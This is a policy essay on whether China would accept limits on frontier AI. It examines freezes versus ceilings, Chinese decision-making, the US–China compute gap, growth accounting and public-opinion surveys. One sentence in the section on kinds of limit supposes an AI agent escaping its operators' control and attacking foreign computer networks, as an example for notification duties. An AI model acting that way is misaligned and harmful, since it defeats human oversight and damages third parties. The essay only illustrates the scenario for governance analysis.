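# Chinese attitudes to technology and growth, and whether Beijing would accept limits on AI

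## The question and the background to it

The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are based in China and the United States. China has grown rich quickly since about 2000, and many Chinese people and officials credit technology for it. People often argue from this experience that Beijing, the Chinese central government, will never agree to restrain AI. This argument combines four separate claims.

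1. Rapid growth made Chinese people favourable to technology.
2. Chinese officials share that view, or have to respect it.
3. Beijing will therefore refuse limits on AI development.
4. Any limit that Beijing did accept would not hold.

Chinese public attitudes to AI, Beijing's willingness to accept limits, and whether those limits would hold are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. People can like a technology and still want rules for it, and a government can share its public's enthusiasm while fearing what a rival, or one of its own companies, might do with it. The claim that a limit would not hold is about cheating and whether it could be detected, rather than Chinese attitudes to technology, and can be raised about Washington too.

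The question became urgent in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI companies, called for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet shortly afterwards, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both leaders rejected the idea. Washington could still usefully propose other limits if Beijing refused only this kind, but not if it would refuse them all.

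### Four kinds of limit

The mildest arrangement is notification, a duty to warn or inform the other side. If an AI agent escaped its operators' control and started attacking computer networks abroad, the government of the country it came from would have to tell the other government. Neither country would have to stop building or using anything, but the one giving the warning would lose some secrecy and face some embarrassment.

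A limit on use restricts what a technology may be used for, but not its development. China and the United States already have one, at least as a political statement. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The statement rules out handing that decision to AI but doesn't slow AI development.

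A limit on AI development restricts what may be built, or how fast, and has two main forms. A freeze stops everyone from advancing beyond where they are now. For example, both governments might forbid their companies to train any model more capable than the best one they already have. A ceiling allows everyone to build up to a set level of capability or computing power. For example, it might ban any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation.

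For the country that is behind in AI, a freeze and a ceiling have nearly opposite effects. A freeze keeps the leader ahead for as long as it lasts, while a ceiling set above both countries' current capabilities stops the leader first and lets the follower catch up. So a Chinese government that cared only about catching up would have good reason to refuse a freeze but might welcome a ceiling. An American government that cared only about staying ahead would have the reverse preferences, so Chinese reluctance is not necessarily the only obstacle to limits.

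Whether China would accept limits on AI can depend as much on how a limit is worded as on its subject. ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026), a short digest of expert opinion, reports support for curbing AI-enabled biological weapons alongside the view that slowing AI as a whole is a zero-sum problem. But "curbing AI-enabled biological weapons" could mean a promise not to use AI to design a pathogen, which is a limit on use. It could also mean a promise not to train any model able to design one, which is a ceiling on what models can do and would require companies to change what they build.

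### Who decides in China

The Communist Party has authority over the Chinese state, and its top leaders, Xi as general secretary and the rest of the small Politburo Standing Committee, make decisions of this size. Ministries prepare the options and carry out the decision.

Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, describes how little can stop China's leadership from pursuing the AI policy it chooses. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 Xi urged the government to mobilise national resources to speed up AI's use across the economy. Once the leadership marks a technology as strategic, local governments, banks, companies and research institutes all come under pressure to follow its lead. Experts may advise and citizens may complain online, within limits, but neither can force a change. Company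 founders have learned that they can't either. When Meta tried to buy the Chinese AI company Manus, the authorities barred Manus executives from leaving the country during an investigation and eventually blocked the sale on national security grounds.

Wang is a human rights advocate and writes as one, but the description matters here because it weakens the idea that officials *have to* respect public enthusiasm for technology, since the public has few ways to make them. The leadership would also face no hostile court or independent industry lobby, whether it decided to accept a ceiling on AI or to abandon one.

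Centralised does not mean that every office wants the same thing, and four of them matter most here.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates with other governments and speaks to them in public. Its department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at the first official AI talks with the United States in May 2024, supported by the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs infers from this that China treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had treated climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them more as a matter of security and risk.

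The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, supervises AI services offered to the Chinese public and would probably play a large part in enforcing any new rule within China. The Ministry of Commerce handles trade negotiations and runs China's export controls, so any deal exchanging AI limits for access to chips would go through it. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, would almost certainly have a say on whether foreign inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre.

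Geopolitechs's list of agencies for 2024 includes neither the commerce ministry nor the state security ministry, though the list may be incomplete. A delegation of diplomats and technical regulators can discuss principles and warnings, but a serious negotiation over computing power would need the officials who deal with chips and espionage. Who attends future talks will be a better sign of their ambition than the wording of the statements issued afterwards.

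### How to read Chinese statements

Outsiders rarely see the leadership deliberate. They see what people say in public, and those people speak with very different authority.

A ministry spokesman gives the government's official position. On 19 May 2026 the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun announced that Xi and Trump had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. On 14 September Guo dismissed the American discussion of AI's dangers as "fear-mongering", in a remark that Forlini quoted. The two statements are consistent, because a government can agree to talk about AI without agreeing to slow it down. A spokesman's answer shows what the government wants foreigners to hear that day, but it is little evidence of what Chinese negotiators would concede in private if the other side offered something in return.

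State newspapers are further from policy. In September the *Global Times*, which belongs to the Party's *People's Daily*, published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts argued that both American camps, those who want to slow AI and those who refuse to, aim to contain China. The article is good evidence that the Party is content to see this argument published in English for foreign readers, but poor evidence that the leadership has ruled anything out.

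Gao Wen, a scientist on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). The leadership is therefore likely to hear this view from at least one of its advisers. Gao also directs a large research laboratory in Shenzhen and has a laboratory director's usual reasons to dislike restrictions. Gao's remark is advice that the leadership can ignore, and so is a Chinese scientist's call for strict limits.

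An outsider can learn very little about how many people in China agree with a policy from a lack of public objection, because critics risk being censored. Wang recounts that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who had warned about surveillance and a national digital identity system, and suspended the professor's social media account.

American statements are also weak evidence of settled policy. In May Trump told Fox News that competition with China made guardrails on AI hard to agree on, then said "we want to have some guardrails". In September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Texts that both governments have agreed to, and laws that officials enforce, are better evidence than remarks from either capital.

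### How far apart the two countries are

The United States leads China in frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The American government's testers get similar results. In April 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but its figures fall within Epoch AI's range.

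Other measures make the gap look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. Later that month, 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026), in the Korean *Electronic Times*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked fourth on a widely used index, three points behind the best American model. These numbers may well be right, but a gap in points depends heavily on which tests are included. On graduate-level science questions, nearly all of which strong models now answer correctly, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91 percent and the best American model in its comparison at 95 or 96. On a private test that asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and the best American model 80. The gap also varies by field. In July, the British and American testers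 UK AISI and CAISI found an earlier Moonshot model well behind the newest American ones at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Outside testers also mostly compare released models, so these comparisons miss whatever the laboratories keep to themselves.

The gap in computing power is much greater. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compares Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

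Cottier and Bye started with satellite images of the cooling equipment on each building. The number and size of the cooling units indicate how much heat a building can shed, and so how much electricity its computers can draw. Combining this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they calculated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running at Horinger. They then converted the total into equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Huawei's main chip at the site does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips do two and a half times the work of one. They estimated Horinger's total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range would give Horinger only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

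The gap between two sites may differ from the gap between two countries, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. But production figures also indicate that China is behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That somewhat overstates China's disadvantage, since Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips where they can get them.

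A freeze on data centres today would leave Colossus 2 with fourteen times the computing capacity of Horinger. A ceiling of, say, 200,000 H100-equivalents per site would require SpaceX to switch off more than four-fifths of Colossus 2. It would not constrain Horinger for years, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 there in early 2028.

### Export controls

Much of the gap in computing power comes from American export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of Chinese data centres and make it hard for China to manufacture equivalents. Huawei has to use an older generation of chipmaking technology, and it is short of the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio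 to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Differences in spending also contribute to the gap. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes the controls as using semiconductors to hold back Chinese AI. Americans disagree about how tight the controls should be. The Council on Foreign Relations warned against selling China the H200, an Nvidia chip older than the company's current best, arguing that three million of them in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Beijing has objected to the controls since the official AI talks began. From Beijing's point of view, Washington alone has already set a limit on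 China's AI development that does not bind American companies at home, and any proposed freeze would add to it.

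## What a quarter century of growth taught about technology

The forecast that Beijing will never restrain AI starts from the claim that rapid growth made Chinese people favour technology. Output per person did grow rapidly, rising nearly sixfold after inflation, from $2,237 in 2000 to $13,122 in 2024, or about 7.6 percent a year, according to World Bank figures in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China*. It grew another 5.1 percent in 2025, when the whole economy produced about 140 trillion yuan (roughly $20 trillion), according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

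Growth at these rates compounds quickly. At 8 percent a year, income doubles in nine years and after 25 years is about 6.8 times what it was. At 2 percent, it takes 35 years to double and after 25 years is only 1.6 times what it was. American output per person has recently grown at just under 2 percent a year, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*. A Chinese worker who was 20 in 2000 saw average output per person double by the age of 28 and quadruple by 37. With 2 percent growth, that worker would have been 55 at the first doubling.

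Poverty fell on a similar scale, though over a longer period. The number of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell by close to 800 million in 40 years, according to *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), which the World Bank wrote with a Chinese government research centre. The share of the population below that line fell from 88 percent in 1981 to 0.3 percent in 2018. That line is very low, and many people above it are still vulnerable.

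Many economists distrust the official growth figures because local officials have targets to meet. *China* (Xia 2026), a study for the research arm of the bank BBVA, cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that the economy shrank in 2022, when the official figures showed growth. But even if growth had been two percentage points slower every year than reported, output per person would still have risen about 3.7 times between 2000 and 2024.

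People could also see the change around them. China had no high-speed railway in 2003. By 2025 it had about 50,000 kilometres, nearly six times what the whole European Union had in 2023, and the network reaches 97 percent of Chinese cities with more than half a million people (Zilan Qian, *Asterisk*, 2026). Most shoppers went straight from cash to paying by phone, including many who had never had a bank card. Older people have seen the most change. In openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*, successful middle-aged technology entrepreneurs remember eating meat once a year and earning $10 a month as university graduates.

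Someone born in China in 2000 grew up during the boom but has worked only during the slowdown. Output per person grew by almost 10 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, and by less than 5 percent a year from 2019 to 2024. *Across Generations in the Tech Race* (Shan and Chua, 2025) reports that younger Chinese are more cautious about technology than their elders, and the slowdown may help explain why.

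### What officials teach about technology

Chinese officials have long taught that technology makes a country strong as well as rich. Schoolchildren learn the saying "those who fall behind get beaten", which Mao Zedong adapted in 1956 from a remark Stalin made in 1931. They also learn that the Qing dynasty closed China off from the world, missed the industrial revolution and then lost wars to European powers and Japan, in a period that began with the Opium Wars and that Chinese people call the Century of Humiliation. The saying is about China's position relative to other countries, so China can get richer every year and still fall behind.

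Deng Xiaoping, who led the market reforms that began in 1978, made technology central to economic policy. In 1988 he declared science and technology the "primary productive force". In Marxist theory, the productive forces are the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses to make things, and they ultimately shape the rest of its life. His declaration also raised the standing of scientists and teachers.

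Yang (2021), in *论科学技术是第一生产力*, traces how the phrase became policy. In May 1995 the Party and the government called science and technology the decisive factor in national strength, and adopted a strategy of reviving the country through science and education. New research programmes and a fund for small technology companies followed. In 2006 the leadership set the goal of becoming an "innovative country" and issued a science and technology plan through 2020. The plan promoted indigenous innovation, which meant developing important technologies in China instead of depending on foreign ones.

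Xi Jinping uses the phrase "new quality productive forces" for growth that comes from advanced technology rather than from adding workers and buildings. The statistics bureau uses it in its communiqué for 2025 to introduce figures on high-tech manufacturing, which grew 9.4 percent, and on the output of robots and computer servers. According to *科技创新和产业创新融合的路径与评价体系研究* (2025), a report from the government research institute CAICT, the phrase also appears in the Party leadership's guidance for the 2026–30 five-year plan, alongside faster progress towards technological self-reliance.

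The government and companies have backed the slogans with money. Spending on research and development rose from 2.44 trillion yuan in 2020 to 3.93 trillion in 2025, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026). The 2025 figure was about 2.8 percent of GDP.

### How much of the growth came from technology

Economists usually approach this question with growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. Brandt, Litwack and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Productivity Trends in China*, start from a standard equation:

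Y = A × K^α × (L × H)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and H is their education. The exponent α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. A is total factor productivity, or TFP, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of capital and labour. Dividing both sides by the number of workers and converting to growth rates gives:

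growth in output per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + (1−α) × growth in education per worker + growth in TFP

Statisticians can estimate everything in this equation except TFP, so economists calculate TFP as whatever is left over. Suppose output per worker grows by 9 percent and capital per worker by 12 percent, α is one half, and education stays the same. Capital then accounts for six percentage points of the growth and TFP for the other three.

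China's growth in the 2000s looked much like this example. Brandt and colleagues attribute 5.9 points of annual growth in output per worker in 2000–09 to physical capital and 3.1 points to TFP. In 2010–19 capital contributed 5.6 points and TFP only 1.1, so TFP's share of the growth fell from about a third to about 15 percent. The fall may be smaller, because Xia notes that the latest version of the Penn World Table, a standard international dataset, now uses China's official figures and therefore shows a milder slowdown than earlier versions did.

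After the 2008 financial crisis, the government invested heavily in housing and infrastructure, including high-speed rail, and each additional yuan of investment produced less growth than before. Passengers experience high-speed rail as new technology, but in growth accounting the track and trains count as capital.

The government's own figure for technology's contribution is much higher. Officials used to publish a "contribution rate of scientific and technological progress". The science minister, Wan Gang, said it had risen from 52.2 percent in 2012 to 57.5 percent, TRT World (2018) reported. Huanqiu's *我国科技进步贡献率已达59.5% 创新驱动发展战略深入推进* gives 59.5 percent for 2019. The rate seems to mean that science and technology produced more than half of China's growth, and officials encouraged that reading. In Xinhua's *Innovation contributes more to China's growth* (2017), a vice-minister presents the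 figure together with high-speed rail, hybrid rice and electric cars.

But Jiang (1999), in *科技进步与中国区域不均衡增长*, shows how economists derive such a rate:

contribution rate = 1 − (α × capital growth + β × labour growth) ÷ output growth

Here β is labour's share of income. The "contribution of science" is the same leftover as TFP, expressed as a share of growth. It includes anything that raises output without adding capital or workers, such as a farmhand moving to a more productive factory job or a state company getting a better manager.

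The result also depends heavily on the value chosen for α. Suppose output grows by 10 percent, capital by 12 percent and the number of workers by 1 percent. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.7, science gets credit for 57 percent of the growth. If both are 0.5, it gets 35 percent.

Officials didn't necessarily make the number up. *中国科技进步贡献率测度*, a study from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used a different method and arrived at 54.2 percent for 2017. But the calculation can't establish everything the rate's name implies. Government departments stopped measuring the rate in 2021, according to a note in *China's Innovation Index in 2021* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2022).

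Economists disagree with one another almost as much as with the government. Brandt and colleagues cite a review of 150 papers that put total factor productivity's share of China's growth since 1978 at about a fifth, and the economist Zhu Xiaodong's calculation that it was 78 percent for 1979–2008.

Much of the disagreement is about investment that would not have happened without higher productivity. When a better production method makes factories more profitable, companies build more of them. Standard growth accounting credits the extra factories to capital, while Zhu's method credits them to TFP. Brandt and colleagues applied both methods to the same 1980–2009 data, and TFP's share of growth was 40 percent with the standard method and about 80 percent with Zhu's.

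Standard growth accounting may also understate technology's contribution because new machines bring technology with them. When a Chinese textile company replaces an old loom with a modern one, it adopts new technology, but the accounts may record only a capital purchase. Xu (2013), in *资本积累与技术进步*, argues that investment is the most important form of technical progress for a developing country. Liu and Gong (2022), in *面向高质量发展的新增长分析框架、TFP测度与驱动因素*, find support for this in data from 1978 to 2017. They conclude that most productivity growth in the second half of that period came from improvements embodied in capital and labour.

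But a good deal of TFP growth has little to do with new inventions. Farming employed 75 percent of Chinese workers in 1978 and 26 percent in 2019. Brandt and colleagues estimate that the movement of workers between sectors supplied about a fifth of the growth in output per worker from 1980 to 2019, and they think this may be too high. Most of the rest came from higher productivity within each sector, where competition mattered as well as technology. Before the financial crisis, new companies replacing old ones accounted for more than two-thirds of TFP growth in manufacturing. Some of those companies had better machines, but they could not have entered the market without reforms.

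The contribution of trade is harder to isolate because growth accounting has no separate term for it. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which gave its exporters more secure access to foreign markets. Export earnings helped pay for machines, foreign investors brought production methods, and export factories hired people from the countryside, so the effects of trade are spread across capital and TFP. Liu and Gong find that trade's effect on productivity varied considerably by period and region. The World Bank attributes the fall in poverty partly to exports, along with farm reforms, labour-intensive factories, urbanisation and infrastructure.

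Technology could well matter more to China's growth in future than it has so far, and Beijing is counting on it. *Is China in a High-Tech, Low-Productivity Trap?* (Hammer and Yusuf, 2020) describes how planners turned to technology as the returns on additional investment declined. The results so far are mixed. China has become a formidable competitor in electric vehicles and batteries, but Xia finds that productivity growth slowed in 21 of 31 branches of manufacturing between 2018 and 2023. The National Bureau of Statistics of China estimates that new industries and business models made up 18.39 percent of the economy in 2025 (*The Value Added of the "Three New" Economy in 2025*, 2026).

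Technology therefore deserves much of the credit for China's growth, though probably less than the official figure suggests, and it would not have produced that growth without investment, trade and market reform. For most of the period, this technology largely existed elsewhere already. Chinese companies bought it, learned from it and used it at enormous scale. This is strong evidence that spreading technology through an economy helps it grow, but much weaker evidence that a country has to invent the technology first. A freeze on frontier AI would still let China use existing models in its factories and hospitals, which is closer to how it got rich than building new ones would be.

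Beijing has good reason to reply that other countries can withhold the technology they invent. In 2019 the first Trump administration barred American companies from selling parts to Huawei, and export controls have since limited China's access to chips. But this is an argument about security and dependence, which the growth figures can't settle.

### The layoffs of the 1990s and the "last bus"

Qian offers a different explanation for why Chinese people seem so keen on AI. In this account, they learned from the 1990s that nobody can stop a great economic change and that anyone who doesn't join it in time will be left behind.

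Market reform had exposed China's state companies to competition, and many were making heavy losses. In 1997 the government decided to keep the strategic ones and let the rest merge, restructure or collapse. Its slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999 more than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off.

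Many of these people lost far more than their wages. The work unit, or *danwei*, had provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, and colleagues were neighbours. The government set up re-employment centres, gave tax breaks to companies that hired the unemployed and introduced a minimum income for city residents. But the money often fell short or never arrived. In one case an official embezzled subsidies meant for 556 laid-off workers. Many of the unemployed were in their forties and fifties, while foreign companies wanted graduates or young migrants who would work for less.

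Meanwhile the economy of the Pearl River Delta, in the south-east next to Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Because some people were getting rich while others lost everything, it was easy to blame the losers. Villagers in the north-eastern province of Liaoning told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbours who had failed to find work abroad. If others had managed it, they asked, why couldn't these people?

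Xiang calls the resulting state of mind the "last bus" mentality. People believe each opportunity may be their last, so they rush to take it without asking much about where it leads. Official language encourages this by presenting each change as inevitable. A leading state newspaper warned in 2019 that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye".

Qian sees the same pattern in later crazes. Around 2000, tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to shout English phrases, and in the late 2010s millions took up coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI, and in 2026 people queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw, despite official warnings about its security. Even mobile payment can feel compulsory to people who find it useful, because anyone who refuses to use it will have trouble paying in most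 shops.

This account is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the growth. The layoffs hit hardest in the north-east, which had about 8.5 percent of China's population in 2000. Qian argues that the mentality then spread across regions and classes, but supports this mainly with Xiang's observations and examples that ordinary ambition could also explain. Parents who paid for English lessons may simply have wanted better jobs for their children. The layoffs also came from market reform, so people may have learned from them to fear unemployment more than to accept technology.

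Qian doesn't deny that many Chinese people are sincerely enthusiastic about AI, particularly those who did well out of the 1990s. The two explanations can be true of the same person. Both also fit the age gap, because older people lived through the fastest growth and the worst layoffs.

### What these lessons imply for limits

People who like technology because it has improved their daily lives would probably care most about limits on its use. A rule that took away a payment app or a useful medical assistant would be unpopular, but people would notice a freeze on training more capable models much less, at least until better products appeared abroad or promised improvements failed to arrive. Their support also depends on results, so it would probably weaken if people started losing their jobs to AI.

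People who learned at school that weaker countries get beaten would probably resent a freeze on AI that kept China in second place, but they might accept a ceiling that let it catch up. They would also be suspicious of any agreement they thought Washington might break.

If Qian is right, people hurry to adopt AI largely because they expect everyone else to do so. A limit on China alone would then feel like being forced to fall behind, whereas a limit on all countries would remove much of the reason to hurry. People used to adapting to state decisions might adapt to a global limit too, but they would be unlikely to campaign for it, since they learned in the 1990s that they had no say in such decisions.

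High approval of AI therefore doesn't show how strongly Chinese people would oppose limits on it. To find out, researchers would have to ask them about particular limits, and whether their answers would change if Americans had to accept the same ones.

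## What surveys show about Chinese attitudes to technology and AI

Pollsters have often asked Chinese people whether AI does more good than harm, and people in few other countries are as likely to say yes. Pollsters have asked much less about limits on AI, and Chinese people are more divided on those questions.

### How optimistic Chinese respondents are

The highest figures come from the polling company Ipsos, whose yearly international survey asks people whether they agree that AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, and 59 percent of them agreed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review of the field. Zilan Qian's essay in Asterisk, *China's Last Bus*, puts the Chinese share above 85 percent and the American share below 45. China's figure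 had risen by nine points since 2022. Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese data separately and may have left them out of its own reports, so outsiders will find the Chinese sample harder to check than the others.

The same survey found that people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and that fewer than half of them were nervous about it. In China, 78 percent expected AI to save them time, compared with 56 percent across all the countries surveyed.

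*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reports a lower figure for China, where 69 percent said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. Only Nigeria scored higher, at 74 percent, and the American figure was 35 percent. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, with just over 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked how the benefits compared with the risks "for you personally", sometimes naming an application such as healthcare.

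Much of the difference between 69 and 85 percent probably comes from the wording. Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a favourable statement, which tends to attract agreement. The Melbourne researchers let people answer that benefits and risks were balanced. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the study's China summary, reports that only 10 percent of Chinese respondents said the risks were greater, which leaves about 21 percent who saw a balance. Timing may also have mattered, because China's DeepSeek became world-famous in late January 2025, just after the Melbourne survey closed and two months before the Ipsos one opened.

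Chinese respondents are more positive than Americans on both questions, by 34 points in one survey and at least 40 in the other. But both questions are about AI in products and services, not whether companies should build more powerful models.

### What they worry about

Chinese respondents differ from others much more in what they hope to gain from AI than in what they fear. In the Melbourne survey, 67 percent of them were concerned about bad outcomes, the lowest share of any country but not far below the average of 79 percent. Half had already experienced or seen some harm, most often inaccurate results. The top worry in China was losing jobs, alone or tied with another worry, while in nearly every other country it was either hacking or losing contact with human beings.

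About half of internet-using adults in both China and the United States agree that AI might replace their jobs, according to S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). Many Chinese people seem to expect AI to be good for them on balance while also thinking they could lose their job to it, so their optimism can't simply come from being unaware of that risk.

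The best evidence on how Chinese opinion has changed comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute. Its polling laboratory asked 4,000 people about AI in July 2019 and another 5,000 in July 2023, all of them adult internet users in the larger cities. The laboratory scored their agreement with each statement out of 100. The figures are average scores, not the percentage of people who agreed.

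Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compared the two rounds. Agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell, and agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points. Both changes appeared among younger and older people, and among those with and without degrees. Attention to AI as a topic dropped from 67.5 to 59.8, even though people were using it more. By 2023 more than 80 percent had encountered facial recognition. Respondents followed AI news about fraud most closely, after a swindler used AI to take 4.3 million yuan from a company executive in Fuzhou in ten minutes.

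Respondents also became less sure of China's position in AI. Agreement that Chinese AI was among the best in the world fell from about 70 to 60, and more people thought it could not match American AI. Yang and Zhang partly attribute this to the release of ChatGPT. People were also more anxious about failing to keep up with technology, particularly those over 35 and those without a degree.

The fall in optimism between 2019 and 2023 can be consistent with the rise that Ipsos found between 2022 and 2025, because the periods barely overlap. In July 2023 Chinese companies had not yet opened their chatbots to the general public, but by 2025 millions of people were using them for free. Public opinion has changed so much in a few years that it is a poor basis for predicting what people will never accept.

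### What they say about rules and pauses

Most Chinese respondents want AI to be regulated, but they are more likely than people elsewhere to think existing rules are enough. In the Melbourne survey, 63 percent said regulation was necessary, compared with 70 percent worldwide, and 69 percent thought existing laws and safeguards were sufficient, compared with 43 percent worldwide. Only 49 percent, however, knew of any Chinese rules or policies on AI. A larger share, 86 percent, wanted laws and other action against AI-generated misinformation.

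The Melbourne researchers found clear majorities for international regulation of AI in every country they surveyed, including China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared people's preferences for national and international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. Both findings can be right, since people may support international rules but still prefer national ones. If so, the Chinese public might be more comfortable with a treaty that Chinese officials enforced at home than with a powerful foreign inspectorate.

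Some recent polling covers limits on how AI is used. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). It asked about military AI, including whether they opposed weapons that kill without human control. Recent evidence on attitudes to slowing AI development itself is scarce.

The most direct question about a slowdown went to students in April 2024. Researchers recruited 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, through message boards that only students there can use. They asked whether development of large AI systems should pause for at least six months worldwide. About 43 percent disagreed, 35 percent agreed and 21 percent were neutral or unsure, according to Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*

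The students were as optimistic as other Chinese respondents. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm. Sixty-four percent disagreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and 17 percent agreed. But 85 percent wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61 percent disagreed that it would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

The proposal was in effect a short freeze that would also bind Americans. More students opposed it than supported it, but a third were in favour, which is a lot for students at China's top universities, many of whom could expect to benefit from AI. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question in 2023, 58 to 61 percent were in favour. That comparison exaggerates the difference between the countries, because YouGov polled ordinary adults soon after a well-known open letter called for a pause, while the students answered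 a year later.

In an earlier poll of the Chinese public by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a research group in Beijing, support for limits on AI varied greatly with the kind of limit. About 27 percent supported a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and under 6 percent supported a pause in all research on large models. But 91 percent supported compulsory ethics and safety rules for every large model used in social services.

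These questions did not describe a ceiling that would let China catch up, or compare a limit on everyone with a limit on China alone. The students also answered more than two years before the American companies' proposals of September 2026. The results are good evidence that optimistic Chinese respondents may still want strict rules, but weaker evidence of how the public would react to an actual agreement.

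### How far to trust the answers

Online surveys miss people who are not online, who in China are disproportionately old, poor and rural. The Melbourne researchers matched their samples to each country's population by age, sex and region, but Stanford HAI warns that such surveys can still include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences left rural areas out of its survey.

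This probably changes the size of the Chinese figure more than its rank. Suppose the Melbourne survey could not reach a fifth of Chinese adults, and none of them thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. If the survey was accurate for everyone else, the true national figure would be 55 percent instead of 69, still 20 points above the American one.

Missing these people could also affect the results on regulation. Across the countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. If the same is true within China, surveys that include too many of them will understate how much the public wants safety rules.

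A lack of candour is harder to correct for. AI is a national priority that Xi has promoted, so telling a stranger that it does more harm than good comes close to criticising the leadership. Saying that the government should regulate AI is safe, and some of the 85 percent of students who said so may have been in the habit of agreeing that the government should regulate things. But respondents don't always give safe answers. More of the students ranked surveillance as the top risk of AI than any other risk, and the Chinese state is the country's main user of surveillance technology. Sincere optimism in China would be as low as the American 35 percent only if about half of those who gave the Melbourne researchers the optimistic answer were hiding another view. Some probably were, but half seems a lot for an anonymous questionnaire about a consumer technology.

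A question about benefits and drawbacks also can't separate people who like AI from people who feel they have no choice but to use it. A nurse who enjoys using an AI assistant and an accountant who uses one only because colleagues do may both say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Yang and Zhang found rising anxiety about keeping up, which suggests that China has a good many people like the accountant, as the "last bus" account predicts. The finding doesn't show what share of the optimists they are.

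### Whether growth explains the optimism

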